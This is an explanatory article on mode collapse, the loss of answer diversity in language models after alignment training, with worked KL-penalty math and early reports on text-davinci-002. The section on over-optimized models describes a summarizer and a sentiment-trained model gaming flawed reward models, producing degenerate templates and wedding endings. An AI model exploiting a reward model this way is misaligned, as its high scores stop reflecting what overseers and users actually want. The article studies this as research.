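# Mode collapse and loss of output diversity after alignment training

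## How alignment training changes a model's range of answers

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on human judgments of quality. This training makes the model more useful but also more repetitive. When asked many times for a joke, a story or a random name, an assistant tends to repeat a few answers. Researchers call the extreme form mode collapse, in which the model gives nearly all the probability to one or a few of many acceptable answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for a random persona 10,000 times, and more than one in ten of the personas had the first name Astrid.

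A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Post-training is all the training that comes after that, and a model that has gone through it is called aligned, whether or not its values are good.

### Answers as samples

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Each answer is one sample from that distribution, and repeating the request draws another.

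Before drawing each token, the software can adjust the token probabilities with a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%.

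Raising the temperature is a limited remedy for repetition because it acts on tokens and only indirectly on ideas. Tevet and Berant (2020) concluded in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that varying temperature and similar settings mostly changes the form of a text, not its content. Post-training can also make a distribution so lopsided that a moderate increase in temperature barely changes it. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and its only rival has 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves the favorite at 99%. A high enough temperature flattens any distribution, so the writer Gwern overstates the problem in the note *Generative AI mode collapse*, which calls temperature useless after such training and describes the distribution as the same at every setting. But raising the temperature also gives more probability to thousands of tokens that make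 no sense at that point in the text, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw quality fall sharply when they tried it on their personas.

### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining produces the base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If half of the passages that begin a certain way continue with A and half with B, the best prediction is 50% each. The loss is large when the model gives very little probability to a continuation that does occur. Tevet and Berant give the example of a dialogue model that puts all its probability on "I don't know". Its loss becomes infinite as soon as the real reply is anything else. Pretraining therefore strongly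 pushes a base model to cover the range of human text, including the offensive and false parts. The model may also answer a question with more questions, because questions on web pages are often followed by more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. This objective doesn't favor a single reply, so the variety of the model's answers depends heavily on the variety of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can end up either less or more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. The examples can also be narrow. One branch of Olmo 3, the open model family studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples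 that came from only two other models.

Next, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict those picks. The prediction usually depends only on the gap between the two scores. If they are equal, each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being picked, and if one is a point higher, that answer's chance is about 73%. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

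In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, taken over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart, and a larger β makes drifting more costly. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. Korbak explains why the penalty is there: without it, the best solution is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. With it, the best solution keeps some spread, in an amount that depends on β and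 on the gaps between scores.

RLHF changes the training objective in the way that matters most for diversity. A base model does well by giving each answer a probability that matches its share of the training data. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF instead gives the model an incentive to produce high-scoring text with high probability, however common that text is in the training data.

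Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model. DPO also uses the weight β, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a single formula for the ideal outcome of both methods.

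Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The open training recipe *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it as a final stage, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes it as a technique for subjects in which developers can write prompts with checkable answers. Different correct solutions all earn the same reward. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when answers tie in this way, a model can still maximize a plain reward objective by putting all its probability on one of them.

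Current models often combine these methods. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both branches of Olmo 3 share an SFT stage on reasoning examples. The Instruct branch then goes through a second SFT stage, followed by DPO and RLVR, while the Think branch goes directly to DPO and RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues add that the RLVR stage has no KL penalty, so it lacks the restraint included in the RLHF formula.

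### Entropy, ideas and mode collapse

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each outcome, and is measured in bits. A distribution with one certain outcome has 0 bits of entropy, one with two equally likely outcomes has 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The value depends on what is counted as an outcome.

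| What the model tells | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over jokes |
|---|---|---|
| One joke in four paraphrases, 25% each | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Four different jokes, 25% each | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four different jokes, one at 97% and three at 1% each | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

The first two models have the same entropy over wordings, but one model's answers contain a single idea and the other's contain four. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, make the same point with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. Its entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94 over wordings and 0.33 over meanings. They count two answers as one meaning when each implies the other in the context of the question.

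Entropy can fall without the loss of any good answers. Suppose a base model produces four jokes with 15% probability each and forty pieces of gibberish with 1% probability each, giving an entropy of about 4.3 bits. If post-training removes the gibberish and leaves the jokes at 25% each, entropy drops to 2 bits even though every joke survives. Karouzos and colleagues therefore separate the diversity lost by removing wrong answers from the diversity lost among right ones, and *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

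Only the third model in the table shows mode collapse. It can still give three other good answers, but a user would need about a hundred requests to see any particular one. Concentrating on one answer counts as mode collapse only when other answers would also be acceptable, so a model that answers "56" to "What is 7 times 8?" 97% of the time has not collapsed.

Published papers use the term more loosely than this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies "mode collapse" to the concentration on high-reward answers that lowers entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "diversity collapse" and also diagnoses it through entropy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead defines a model as collapsed if its outputs resemble one another more than those of a target do. This definition is the most careful of the three because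 it allows for a model that is too varied, but many creative tasks have no agreed target. A reported fall in entropy is thus weak evidence about the range of ideas in a model's answers until someone has looked at them.

### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" predates chat assistants and comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A mode is a peak of a distribution; in a collection of animal photographs, each species might form one. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) shows that, for any fixed discriminator, the best generator maps every input to the image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. On toy data with several clusters, the generator produced one cluster at a time and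 switched to another as the discriminator learned to reject it. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse, such as generating several pictures of the same dog, as common.

Mode collapse in GANs resembles the loss of diversity in RLHF because both methods score outputs one at a time, never as a collection. However, a GAN that collapses may never have covered the data, while a language model starts post-training from a base model with broad coverage and can lose part of it. A GAN's discriminator also keeps training and can push the generator away from an output it overproduces, whereas the reward model in standard RLHF stays fixed and provides no such pressure.

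Model collapse, a different phenomenon from mode collapse, is the decay that occurs when models train on text that earlier models generated. Over successive rounds, the rare parts of the distribution disappear. The training data causes this, so it can happen without a reward or human raters. The two terms are easily confused. The ICLR conference site lists one workshop paper as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while the site of the research group EleutherAI lists it as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The paper is about how instruction tuning and RLHF affect diversity. The two processes can be connected, since developers use aligned models to write training data, and uniform data gives the next model less to learn from.

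### One prompt or many, wording or viewpoint

Kirk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the variation among answers to one prompt. To measure it, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16 and averaged the results. Across-input diversity is the variation among answers to different prompts, which they measured over a collection of one answer per prompt. A model can lack one kind and still have the other. For example, a model that always gives the same poem about rain and the same, quite different, poem about trains has no per-input diversity but may still have plenty across inputs. Opening every essay with the same sort of sentence reduces across-input diversity, and resampling a single prompt would not reveal this because the pattern only shows when answers to different prompts are compared.

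Answers can vary in wording without varying in content. Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers for replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of five replies ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" Another set gave five ways of saying "not much". Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training reduced variety of meaning in Olmo 3, while variety of wording held steady or rose.

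Answers can also vary in viewpoint. Four answers about banning cars from a city center can make four different arguments and all support the ban. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that RLHF heavily overrepresents the majority opinion when raters disagree, which would narrow the range of viewpoints even if the wording stayed varied. But variation between samples does not always mean that a model represents several viewpoints. Karouzos and colleagues found contradictory answers on contested topics in one branch of Olmo 3 and could not tell whether these reflected several stances or incoherence. A single answer can also convey more than one possibility. Casper and colleagues would rather have a model that is 90% sure say "probably" every time than say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. A model with one default opinion may still argue well for others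 when asked, an ability known as steerability.

### Kinds of evidence

Scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that after a collapse in reinforcement learning, each output still scores highly, and the collapse shows only in measurements across many outputs, which standard training does not include. Researchers have looked for lost diversity with several methods, which measure different things.

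| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early case reports, such as those on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | Does narrowing occur, and what does it look like? | How common it is, and which training caused it |
| Mathematical arguments | What would a perfectly optimized model do under a given objective? | Whether real training gets that far |
| Comparisons of checkpoints (saved copies of a model from each stage) | At which stage does diversity fall, and by how much? | Whether other recipes behave the same way |
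| Audits of deployed models | How similar are the answers people receive, from one product and from its rivals? | The cause, where developers keep their training private |
| Tests against a known distribution, such as a fair coin or an opinion survey | How far is the model from the correct spread? | Tasks for which no correct spread exists |
| Training logs | When does entropy fall, and what happens to accuracy at that point? | Whether ideas disappear along with the entropy |
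| Trials of remedies | Can a new objective, prompt or sampling method restore variety, and at what cost in quality? | Whether the remedy removes the cause or works around it |
| Experiments on users and downstream tasks | Does the narrowing affect people's work, or the models and searches that depend on varied output? | How much comes from alignment, and how much from many people using one model |

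## First reports: repeated answers from text-davinci-002

The November 2022 blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse* popularized the phrase "mode collapse" among people who study language models. In it, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the behavior of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI offered to programmers alongside davinci, the base version of GPT-3. OpenAI's interface showed the probability of each sampled token and of the most likely alternatives, so Janus could see the model's confidence at each step.

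### Bugs, lawyers and the number 97

Janus asked davinci and text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" Even at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. It used almost the same template to answer "Are AIs real?" The replies from davinci to the question about bugs were far more varied. Janus first guessed that text-davinci-002's training examples included tactful answers to controversial questions and that the model had overlearned the pattern.

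Readers who reran the bug question found the template less dominant than the post suggests. After reading the post, one reader had expected the template in about 90% of replies. The model began with "There", which usually led into the template, about 36% of the time. It began with "Yes" about 38% of the time, and another 12% of replies simply stated that bugs are real. Adding a request to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of straightforward replies above 95%. These figures are compatible with what Janus saw, since a model's first word can vary even when the words that follow it are nearly fixed.

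A story prompt made Janus doubt the first guess, that the model had memorized a template for touchy questions. The prompt was the start of a greentext, a short, clipped style of anonymous story from the forum 4chan. Its narrator was a lawyer whom the engineer Blake Lemoine had found for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, the lawyer left early in the story. When Janus restarted the story from a slightly later point, the lawyer still left, and the samples differed mainly in whether the Google employee felt disappointed or relieved. OpenAI's training data probably contained very little like this, so a memorized template was unlikely to explain the repetition. Janus concluded that the tendency to repeat answers had spread to prompts unlike those in training.

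The clearest figures come from a test in which Janus asked davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100. A fair draw would give each number a chance of about 1%. The probabilities from davinci were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. With other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number changed, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

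People asked for a random number favor some numbers over others, so a model that imitates people well should do the same. To rule out imitation as the cause, Janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The probabilities from text-davinci-002 were still lopsided, this time favoring the highest number. Later researchers developed systematic tests based on random draws like these.

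One prompt did produce a fairly even spread. When Janus had text-davinci-002 continue a Python programming session that printed a random integer, the model's probabilities were flatter than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat mostly removed this effect. The model could therefore still produce a near-uniform distribution, but whether it did depended on the prompt's format.

### More than a lower temperature

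Some people told Janus that text-davinci-002 behaved like a base model at a low temperature. If training had sharpened every distribution by the same factor, as a temperature of 0.5 does, sampling at a temperature of 2 would undo the change exactly. When Janus tried higher temperatures on the bug question, the answers barely changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they stayed close to the template until the first nonsense word and soon broke down into word salad, so any temperature high enough to restore the sensible alternatives also produced gibberish.

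The random numbers provide a stronger argument, because no temperature above zero changes the order of the candidates from most to least likely. But text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that 42 often came first in both. It also looked unrelated to the ranking from code-davinci-002, a newer base model that Janus considered a more likely starting point for text-davinci-002. Training had therefore changed which numbers were most likely, as well as how likely they were.

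Janus also considered lowering the probability of any token the model was almost certain about. This doesn't work in general because the model is sometimes right to be almost certain. For example, after the first half of a long word, only one continuation makes sense. The probabilities alone aren't enough to determine which tokens should be that likely.

Janus also argued that whole answers could be attractors, a mathematical term for states to which a system returns after a disturbance. Janus took the model's answer to a version of the bug question, changed some words partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token. After a small change, the model adapted to the new wording but ended in nearly the same way, saying that individuals must decide whether bugs are real. When Janus next inserted a strange clause about people who mistake "mere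 shadows" for substance, the final sentence was word for word the same as before. One of the later edits broke the pattern, and the model concluded that bugs were probably real, again with high confidence.

Janus found no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. The published demonstration consists of only a handful of edits to one answer, but it shows that two answers can differ partway through and still reach the same ending, which the probability of a single token cannot show.

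Questions and instructions were very likely to trigger repeated answers, as were prompts with a passage that the model could copy. Other prompts produced answers nearly as varied as a base model's. Good examples in the prompt could also reduce repetition. The engineer Riley Goodside had posted GPT-3's attempts to describe the shapes of letters, which kept recombining rectangles and lines with little regard to the letter. Janus suspected that the model was text-davinci-002 and gave it a few sample descriptions, each with a different approach. The model then described letters fairly accurately, so its earlier mistakes were partly due to repetition rather than a lack of knowledge about letters.

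### Two over-optimized models

Janus added two older cases from OpenAI in which the training method was known. Both involve over-optimization, or training a model against a reward model for so long that its text gets worse even as its scores keep rising.

In the first case, OpenAI's researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and deliberately published samples from a version that they had optimized too far against its reward model. Its summaries all followed one template, down to misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". The reward model evidently scored this template highly for many kinds of posts. No human rater would have chosen it, so the case shows a flaw in the reward model as well as a loss of variety.

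The second case is an anecdote that Janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given to continue. Usually the transition was plausible, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano said the researchers had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction.

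The weddings appeared across different prompts, while text-davinci-002's favorite ending varied with the prompt. Janus speculated that a model first acquires many separate attractors, which merge into one as optimization continues. A reply to the post offered a simpler explanation. The sentiment score depended only on how happy the text was, so a wedding was the best ending for any story, whereas a model that learns to satisfy requests has a different best answer for each request. If so, more training would not necessarily turn text-davinci-002's many templates into one.

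### The wrong training method

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and Janus assumed throughout that OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-002. On November 19, 2022, Janus retracted this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said otherwise. Janus had discussed the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

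It was easy to mistake text-davinci-002 for a model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the company's instruction-following models, named InstructGPT, described RLHF as the core technique behind them, and made them the default models for customers. OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". The episode still caused resentment in 2025, when one participant in the discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* called the company's account a lie. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the RLHF model, but had done little as an organization to correct the misreading.

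OpenAI's documentation eventually named the method FeedME ("feedback made easy"). It is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on other models' answers that raters scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, shortly after Janus's post.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | Text prediction only (GPT-3) |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model for the two below (GPT-3.5) |
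| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written and top-rated answers (FeedME) |
| text-davinci-003 | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |

After the correction, text-davinci-002 was no longer direct evidence about RLHF, but the correction didn't rule out a role for RLHF. A reader of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models had written the top-rated answers. Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with "very few samples from base models if any". If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already gave repetitive answers, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the repetition from them. FeedME also keeps only the answers that raters like best, so human preference shapes the result even without reinforcement learning. The two over-optimized models were still examples of collapse from training against a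 reward model, though both came from runs that had gone wrong.

### Testing the link to RLHF

In March 2023 another Conjecture researcher compared the models directly. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* measures the entropy of the next-token distribution after requests for a random number. An even choice among the integers from 0 to 100 would have an entropy of about 6.7 bits. OpenAI's interface revealed only some of the probabilities, so the charts include error bars for the most entropy that the hidden probabilities could add.

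The strong preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. The researcher then compared the models on four prompts, two from Janus and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the others. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy. The researcher conceded that this result was weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer with a number in the range.

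The lawyer story was also less distinctive than Janus had thought. When the researcher gave its opening to davinci ten times, the narrator left in six of the continuations, and three others fell into endless repetition. Leaving was therefore a likely continuation for a base model too. However, the temperature was 0.3, which turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into roughly 79–21, so davinci might not produce it as often at a temperature of 1.

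The researcher also gave a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from fine-tuning. RLHF's KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference model, and two distributions with a small enough KL divergence must have similar entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The researcher warned that this bound might be too loose to matter in practice. The penalty also can't protect variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed, since the reference model usually comes from that stage.

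Some commenters pointed out that the first version of the post used davinci as the base model, when code-davinci-002 was the right comparison. The researcher added code-davinci-002 and reported that most of the observations changed little. The exception was that davinci had by far the lowest entropy in one case, while code-davinci-002 never did.

A more serious objection was that next-token entropy can miss the kind of collapse that users notice. A model whose stories all end at a wedding could still vary its wording and have normal entropy at each step. The commenter proposed comparing whole answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The researcher had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up, because it placed similar answers far apart. The objection matters little for random numbers, where one token is the whole answer, but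 it means the entropy results are almost no evidence of how varied the model's stories or poems are.

The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poetry much less varied than text-davinci-002's. After hours of trying to get Japanese waka, a short unrhymed form, the commenter had no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. This is one person's impression, and it runs opposite to the random-number result, though both can be true if a model's random numbers are evenly spread but its poems are all similar. The researcher did not dispute that collapse occurs, and added a note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had found lower entropy after RLHF on some tasks. The post's remaining claim was that nobody had given a strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning.

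Repeated sampling showed that text-davinci-002 gave certain answers unusually often, and that these could be a number, a stock phrase or the ending of a story. Outsiders could not determine the cause from these models because they needed to know each model's training data, which OpenAI had not published. By March 2023 the company was also withdrawing code-davinci-002, the base model needed for a fair comparison. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had already proposed that researchers instead train their own models with different methods on known data.

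## Why optimizing for human preference concentrates probability

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training mathematically, without a company's private data. Given a reward and a training objective, they can derive the exact output distribution of a perfectly trained model. With the settings developers commonly use, that distribution is often much narrower than the raters' own preferences.

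### Maximizing reward alone

Suppose a model can give three answers, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Its average reward is the mean of these rewards, weighted by each answer's probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second answer to the first raises the average by 0.001. This gain is the same whether the first answer has a probability of 10% or 98%, so the average is highest when the model always gives the first answer and never gives the second, even though the second is almost as good.

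If two answers tie for the highest reward, every way of splitting probability between them gives the same expected reward, so the final split depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

### Adding the KL penalty

RLHF subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best distribution under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

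Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward term and the KL term are both averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one average. That average equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the one in the formula. The divergence is lowest when the two match, so the objective is highest when the model's distribution matches the formula exactly.

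*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(reward ÷ β) as the evidence. The formula covers both RLHF and RLVR.

Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, which leaves a rule for the odds between them:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

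Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert score gaps into preference probabilities. Under that formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimized model's odds of producing A rather than B are exp(ln 1.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so A gets about 98% of the probability and B gets 2%.

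*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves the general version for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimum gives it a probability proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

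The paper extends this argument to choices that hardly matter to raters, such as which of two synonyms to use, and claims that the optimal model would pick one of them nearly every time. That depends on β and on how evenly raters are split. An exact 50–50 split leaves the reference odds unchanged. If raters split 52–48 and the reference model gives both words equal probability, the optimal model picks the favored word 69% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99.97% of the time with β at 0.01.

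Majority amplification can also make a model worse at solving problems. The paper describes a hypothetical hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, while 60% of the preferred training examples use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. With the numbers from the worked example, the model would try coordinates about once in 59 attempts.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Rearranging the rule for the odds shows that the reward gap between two answers equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed their odds. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjusts the language model until the formula fits the raters' picks. If 60% of raters picked A and β is 0.1, the best fit again multiplies the odds of A over B by 58. If every rater picked A, a larger change always fits better, so the ideal solution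 gives B zero probability at any β.

### Whether the penalty is to blame

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though without it the most preferred answer would get all the probability. According to the paper, the penalty combines two terms. One is the entropy of the model's answers, which spreads probability out, and the other is how improbable those answers are under the reference model, which keeps the new model close to the old one. A single β sets the weight of both.

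β would have to be 1 to reproduce the raters' 60–40 split in the worked example. That is 10 to 100 times the usual value, and it would also keep the model close to the reference model's flaws. Developers who want a large improvement therefore choose a small β, which weakens this constraint but also reduces entropy. The paper proposes giving each term its own weight. The penalty is better described as too weak to preserve diversity at the usual settings than as the cause of its loss.

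Developers also sometimes want to amplify a majority. The paper notes that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If a question has one right answer and 40% of raters misread it, a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. The formula can't distinguish this case from a real difference in taste, because both produce the same 60–40 split.

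### A nonzero probability can still be negligible

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof starts from the same formula. An exponential is never zero, so any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse onto one answer or a few.

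The first step is correct, but the conclusion follows only if mode collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. They calculate that with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The weaker answer still has a nonzero probability, but it will never be sampled in practice. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because the ratio between the two probabilities still grows exponentially with the reward gap.

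β also determines which of two good answers wins when the better one is rarer. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model gives the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The two end up equally likely only when β is about 0.13. Above that value the familiar answer leads, and below it the better one does. Near the crossing point, both keep a substantial share. At a β of 0.01, the better answer is about ten billion times as likely as the other.

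### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers have blamed the loss of diversity on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, while forward KL averages over the target's. Suppose the target is an even split between two answers and the model gives them 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the model drops the second answer completely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

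Ignoring part of the target can therefore increase a model's reverse KL only modestly, while increasing its forward KL much more. For this reason, researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses these terms to contrast reinforcement learning, which minimizes reverse KL, with SFT, which minimizes forward KL. It adds that a model trained with reverse KL may forget less of what it learned earlier, because it can move one peak of its distribution toward the target and leave the others alone.

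GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the standard contrast between the two directions of KL applies mainly to models that are too simple to match their target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread over both. Both directions recovered both peaks once the fitted distribution had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome. Language models are closer to this second case. If a flexible model still collapses, the more likely reason is that the target itself has only one peak.

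They also worked out what happens when forward KL replaces reverse KL as the penalty in the training objective. The optimum is then

new probability = β × reference probability ÷ (Λ − reward)

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applying both formulas to the earlier example, in which 60% of raters prefer A and the reference model is even, gives these shares for B:

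| β | B's share with a reverse KL penalty | B's share with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 4 × 10^17 | 1.2% |

Both penalties concentrate probability on A as β falls, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main claim. But B's share shrinks exponentially under reverse KL and roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. At a β of 0.01, a sample of 100 answers would probably include B at least once under forward KL and would never include it under reverse KL.

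The direction of the penalty therefore matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues first suggested. In their 2025 abstract, they said that coverage depends primarily on other factors, such as β and the sizes of the rewards. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of penalty among the factors that shape the optimum. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to stop RLVR from reducing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

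### When good answers tie

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. Two correct answers then earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model. This holds for any β and for both directions of KL. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum.

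GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, alongside a small β. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" is too strong here, because the optimum removes wrong answers but keeps the existing balance among the right ones. A model that starts out varied therefore stays varied, and the objective only fails to correct a balance that was already poor.

Their own experiment produced less varied output than this optimum would. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both numbers equally as long as the format was correct. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. The optimum would have kept the starting odds. Unless the starting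 model almost never gave a correctly formatted 2, the optimum can't explain the result, and the cause must lie in how training moves toward it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a cause. They study the simplest possible learner, which has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact slope of the average reward. They define an answer's advantage as its reward minus the model's current average reward. The logarithm of the odds between answers i and j then changes at the rate

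(probability of i × advantage of i) − (probability of j × advantage of j)

Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage. Suppose A and B are both correct and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong answers have the other 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. A's update is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, so A's lead grows even though the two answers are equally good. The larger lead then makes the next updates differ even more. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop and conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or regularization.

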